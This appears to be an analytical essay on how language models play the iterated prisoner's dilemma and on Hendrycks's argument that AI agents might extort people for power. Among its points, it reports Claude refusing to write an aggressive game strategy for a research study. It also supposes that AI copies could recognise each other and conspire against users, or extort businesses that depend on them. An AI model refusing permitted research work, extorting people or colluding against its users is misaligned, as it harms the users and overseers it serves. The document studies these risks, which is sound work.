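In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven evolutionary tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs. Six started with 24 players: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten classic strategies. The classic strategies included TFT, Grim, WSLS, a random player and a "Bayesian" player that estimates which simple strategy it faces and picks the best reply, but no extorter.

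Each match had a fixed chance of ending after each round, which the models knew, and no match went past 30 rounds. Each tournament had five phases, and higher-scoring strategies gained copies between phases. Over the seven tournaments, the models made almost 32,000 moves and wrote a short reason for each.

| Models | Chance that a round is the last | Google model: cooperation, final copies | OpenAI model: cooperation, final copies |
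|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63%, 2 | 81%, 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47%, 2 | 80%, 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85%, 2 | 88%, 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 77%, 2 | 87%, 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2%, 16 | 96%, 0 |
| The same, with random players added | 10% | 84%, 3 | 87%, 2 |

When each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last, always defecting against TFT earned an average of 5.33 points a match, while always cooperating earned 4. Gemini defected almost every time and grew to more than two thirds of the population. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and was extinct by the third phase. The two models' average scores over the tournament were nearly equal (2.21 and 2.17 points a move), probably because GPT-4o mini played only while cooperators remained, whereas Gemini's average includes later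 phases full of defectors.

Gemini won that tournament as an unconditional defector, not as an extorter. By Dimou and McAvoy's formula, a player can enforce an extortion factor only if the chance of another round is above 50 percent. The factor must be at least 2.25 if there is a 25 percent chance that the game stops after each round, and at least 1.31 if the chance is 10 percent. These figures ignore the 30-round limit.

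In the sixth tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a random player back into the population in each phase. Generous TFT and the Bayesian player did best, with four copies each, and both language models forgave more often than in the matching run without added players. Exploiters should have gained if a supply of weak opponents mainly helped them, although one random player among 24 is a small supply.

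The seventh tournament had four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian player and the random player. Claude was the most forgiving. It cooperated 63 percent of the time after a round in which it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Gemini. Gemini and the Bayesian player finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

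Payne and Alloui-Cros call Gemini "Machiavellian", so it is worth checking how close it came to extortion. In the 10 percent tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 99 percent of the time after CC, 3 percent after CD, 20 percent after DC and 8 percent after DD. With the method from *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the nearest extorter has a factor of about 3.8, at a squared distance of 0.14. That extorter would cooperate only 73 percent of the time after mutual cooperation. In a long match with AllC it would earn 3.84 points a round and leave AllC 1.74, while a player with Gemini's four rates would earn 3.08 and leave 2.89. Gemini held grudges, but it took very little from players who always cooperated. (These rates are averages over many opponents, so Gemini may have treated some of them worse.)

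Each tournament ran only once, and rounding hid small differences. A strategy with two copies needed a score about 12 percent above average to gain a third. So in the tournament where no strategy gained or lost a copy, the scores may just have been similar. The models' written reasons are also weak evidence, since a model can give a reason that did not produce its move. The change in Gemini's play as matches got shorter is better evidence that it took their length into account.

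### Strategies written before the match

Companies could also have a model write a strategy once, as ordinary code that people can inspect before running it. For *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each kind for each of three prompts. The first prompt simply described the game, the second also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and the third presented the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic scientists, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

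The strategies then competed in a Moran process with 12 players and 1,000-round matches. A player drew a new strategy of its own kind for every match. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which aggressive players took over:

| Model and prompt | 4 of 12 aggressive at start: no errors, 10% errors | 8 of 12 aggressive at start: no errors, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if scores had no effect | 33, 33 | 67, 67 |
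| GPT-4o, basic | 14, 16 | 66, 59 |
| GPT-4o, with self-criticism | 19, 28 | 49, 63 |
| GPT-4o, real-world situation | 13, 23 | 35, 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic | 4, 15 | 36, 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with self-criticism | 16, 37 | 50, 60 |

Aggressive players usually did worse than chance. In matches without errors, the main exception was GPT-4o with the basic prompt, when aggressive players started as the majority. Neither type has an advantage in that starting population because aggressive and cooperative players both average about 1.94 points a round.

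Errors helped aggressive players in nine of the ten comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors disguise deliberate defection. Errors also made the scores more alike. For Claude with self-criticism, aggressive players in a balanced population averaged about 2.03 points, cooperative players 2.06 and neutral players 2.12. When scores are this close, chance decides most takeovers, and the figure of 37 percent is too close to the 33 percent expected by chance to count as an advantage.

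With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies scored 2.09 points against its cooperative ones, which scored 1.55. This resembles extortion because the points above the mutual-defection payoff were split two to one. But the aggressive strategies lacked the reward for cooperating that makes extortion work. An extorter's opponent does best by always cooperating, whereas an opponent of these strategies raised its score from 1.55 to 1.81 by switching from cooperative to aggressive play.

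### A larger field, and a few persistent defectors

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested language models against 240 established strategies and reported that the models did as well as the best of these strategies. The models cooperated with cooperators and shifted towards defection against frequent defectors. This would be the broadest test of the four, but the paper does not name the models or give separate results for extorters.

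Some of the paper's other results conflict. The introduction says that the models adapted more slowly than people when an opponent changed strategy, but the results give 3.7 rounds for the best model and 5.4 for the ten human participants. The paper also lists an average score of 4.25 points beside a cooperation rate of 81 percent, although a player that cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points with the stated payoffs. The score and the rate may cover different rounds, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

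Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*. They built populations of 104 agents and, in their standard set-up, instructed five never to change their behaviour, which in the prisoner's dilemma meant always defecting. Over five rounds, the cooperation rate fell from 95 to 83 percent with GPT-5.5 and from 78 to 65 percent with GLM-4.7. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average payoff fell by more than 30 percent, to 1.54 points.

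Replacing five of 104 agents with defectors would lower GPT-5.5's cooperation rate from 95.4 to about 90.8 percent even if no other agent changed its behavior. If every pair met equally often and the other agents refused to cooperate with the defectors, the rate would be about 86.4 percent. The measured rate was 83.0 percent, which suggests that ordinary agents also cooperated a little less with one another. Extorters might affect such a population quite differently from these AllD players, because an extorter gives its partners a reason to cooperate.

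Most of the models in these studies are well behind those of late 2026, and tests of the newest models against extorters are hard to find, so the results are a poor guide to what current models would do. Models given the same prompt differed greatly, so there is probably no one typical "AI" way to play.

### A textbook's case that AI agents may extort

In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, uses the prisoner's dilemma in arguing that AI agents could use extortion to gain resources or power. The textbook says that extorters "rarely win tournaments" but can persist under certain conditions. A review answer on its website, under the heading *Game Theory*, is less careful, describing extortion strategies as "often successful" in the game.

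The chapter illustrates extortion with Extort-2, which came 18th of 19 by average score in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament. These are the conditions the chapter names, with the closest evidence for each:

| Condition | Closest evidence | How far it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A small group | Simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund in 2013 | Selection favoured extorters only in populations of up to about ten |
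| Extorters rarely meet one another | The hosts and symbionts in the same study | Hosts succeeded when symbionts evolved 200 times faster, but not at equal speeds |
| Social dynamics that resemble natural selection | The same study, and Stewart and Plotkin's work on generosity | Selection usually removes extorters from a large single population |
| A major change in the environment | No direct test | A change in payoffs can help or hurt an extorter |

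The evidence supports the first two conditions, within limits. The third is too broad because the result depends on the size and structure of the population. For the fourth, the nearest result is that extorters can help a population move toward cooperation, which does not show that they benefit from a shock.

The website's appendix, *Evolutionary Game Theory*, argues that such results matter because evolutionary pressures may act on AI developers and AI systems. *The Selfish Machine* disputes Hendrycks's related argument that natural selection will give AI systems selfish drives. It argues that an evolutionary process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent designers direct it more, and that AI development may be closer to domestication. This weakens the link between tournaments and real systems, because developers can reject a high-scoring agent. But people breed domestic animals for their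 own purposes, and a company might well choose a negotiating agent because it outbargains customers' agents.

### Extortion with and without a threat

Hendrycks defines ordinary extortion as using threats to force a victim to do something unwanted, and says that the game's extortion strategies "bear similarity" to it. The similarity is limited, because the extorter in the game does not threaten to make its opponent worse off than it would be with no cooperation. An AllC player facing a χ = 3 extorter gets a bad deal, but still earns 0.91 points a round more than it would from mutual defection. By contrast, a company that pays $60,000 to recover stolen data worth $100,000 is $60,000 worse off than if the criminals had never attacked.

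The game also leaves out the main difficulty of making a threat, which is getting the victim to believe it. Criminals who destroy the data gain nothing from it directly, so victims may doubt that they would do it. An extorter in the game punishes by defecting, which always gives the higher payoff in a single round. We therefore can't use the game to estimate how often threats would go wrong and end in real harm.

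Some game theorists use the word "extortion" broadly enough to include cases without coercion, as *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) suggests by its title. The broader usage is fine as long as nobody treats evidence about unequal bargains as evidence about ransom.

Hendrycks's other reasons for worrying about AI threats do not depend on the game. Ransomware and hostage-taking already make money. Future AI agents might plan better than people, pursue goals for longer, or threaten harm on a much larger scale, even to simulated minds capable of suffering. An AI that cares impartially about everyone might be easier to threaten, because it would want to prevent harm to any person. The case for worrying rests mainly on these points. Most are untested predictions, and the results on ZD strategies do not strengthen or weaken them much.

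### Partners who can leave

In most of the models, players cannot refuse a match. Real agents often can, which limits how much an extorter can demand. An AllC player earns 1 + 10/(2 + 3χ) points a round against an extorter. If it could average v points elsewhere, it has a reason to stay only if that sum is at least v:

| Average score available elsewhere | Largest extortion factor a partner would accept |
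|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 2.9 | 1.1 |

In a mostly cooperative population, then, an extorter must settle for a nearly equal split if its partners can leave without penalty and know what others offer. A business whose records, software and customers all depend on one company's AI agent may have no good alternative, and the agent could then demand much more.

The freedom to choose partners can also help extorters if only one side has it. In the experiment by Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, extortion was common only among people who could replace their partners. A platform that let large buyers drop sellers' agents, while sellers had no alternative, would recreate that situation.

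### Copies, commitment and speed

The argument that large populations select against extortion relies on extorters treating each other as badly as they treat everyone else. Copies of one AI model might avoid treating each other this way by recognising one another, as Adami and Hintze's tagged players did. Mimics could copy a simple tag, but a cryptographic signature, which proves that a message came from the holder of a secret key, would be much harder to forge.

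But the victims can use the same tools. Cooperators can use signatures to find each other and shut extorters out, and an agent that recognises a known extorter can refuse to deal with it. Copies that can read each other's code might also conspire against their users, so better recognition favours organised groups whatever their aims.

AI agents may also be able to commit to a strategy more easily than people. A developer could fix an agent's strategy and publish it, so that opponents would gain nothing by holding out for better terms. People do seem to respond to this kind of commitment, since in the long games run by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, extortion outscored generosity only when students knew they faced a fixed program. But an opponent can commit too, and against a published, unbending strategy, an extorter has to lower its demands to score higher.

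In the simulations of hosts and symbionts, the slow side became extortionate, so fast-learning AI agents won't necessarily extort slower humans. Being slow to change one's terms helps. A fast agent can still gain if it plans over a long period, as agents trained in opponent shaping did when they exploited learners that adjusted in small steps. An AI system that thinks quickly but keeps the same policy for months might combine both advantages. Nobody has tested that combination against human institutions, which can also keep the same rule for years.

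### When only rank matters

In the 2012 tournament, choosing agents by head-to-head wins would have selected almost the opposite strategies from choosing them by total score.

Rewards for rank can also make spite worthwhile, where spite means accepting a loss to impose one on someone else. If an agent gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 2, its lead grows by 1 point in a contest of two, but in a contest of ten its lead over the average rival shrinks by about 0.8 points, because only one of the nine rivals is harmed.

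The same effect weakens cooperation in the repeated game. As a simple stand-in for rank, let each of N players try to maximise its total score minus the average of the others'. A point that one opponent earns then costs the player λ = 1/(N − 1) points. With Axelrod's payoffs, steady cooperation is the best reply to TFT only if the probability of another round is at least

(2 + 3λ)/(3 + 2λ).

| Competitors | Probability of another round needed |
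|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 67% |

With two competitors, the match would have to be endless to sustain steady cooperation with TFT, because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss and mutual cooperation is worth no more than mutual defection. With a hundred, the required chance of another round is close to the two thirds that Axelrod found for ordinary scores. In a group of six or fewer, a 25 percent chance of stopping after each round would be enough to remove the reason to cooperate steadily with TFT.

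A prize for first place can have a similar effect in larger contests when only two players can still win. Students cooperated less when they could win a €10 bonus for finishing ahead of their partner. AI developers create the same incentive when they train or select agents by their win rate against one rival at a time.

### What designers can change

The simplest change is to reward agents for what they achieve rather than for beating others. A company testing negotiating agents could measure the value of the deals they reach and of those they lose by demanding too much. It could also test them in mixed populations that include extorters, copies of themselves and partners that leave. Both the extorters of 2012 and Hutter's CooperateISO had weaknesses that a few matches against well-chosen opponents would not have revealed.

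Designers can also change the payoffs. Suppose a platform deducts 2 points from an agent for every defection. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 5 − 2 = 3 points, the same as cooperating, so an extorter gains nothing from AllC at any extortion factor. A slightly larger penalty makes cooperation the better move in every round. Penalties work only if someone can detect defection reliably, which is much harder in a negotiation than in a game with two moves. They also apply to accidents, so an agent that defects by mistake 5 percent of the time would lose 0.1 points a round on average.

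For real threats, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* recommends forming coalitions against extorters and punishing attempts at extortion, as criminal law already does. A victim acting alone may lose less by complying, but a coalition can make the attempt unprofitable even if some victims would give in.

Another option, which Hendrycks discusses, is to make agents more altruistic. But an agent that values its partner's points as much as its own will cooperate with anyone in every round, which makes it an ideal victim for an extorter. Agents need some way to stop cooperating with partners that exploit them, and to resume when those partners improve.

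People don't always want more cooperation between agents, either. In Hendrycks's example of two rival shopkeepers, "cooperation" means keeping prices high, and customers benefit when it fails. A platform that lets pricing agents recognise and reward each other could protect them from extortion while making it easier for them to overcharge everyone else. Designers therefore have to consider people outside the game when deciding which outcomes to reward.
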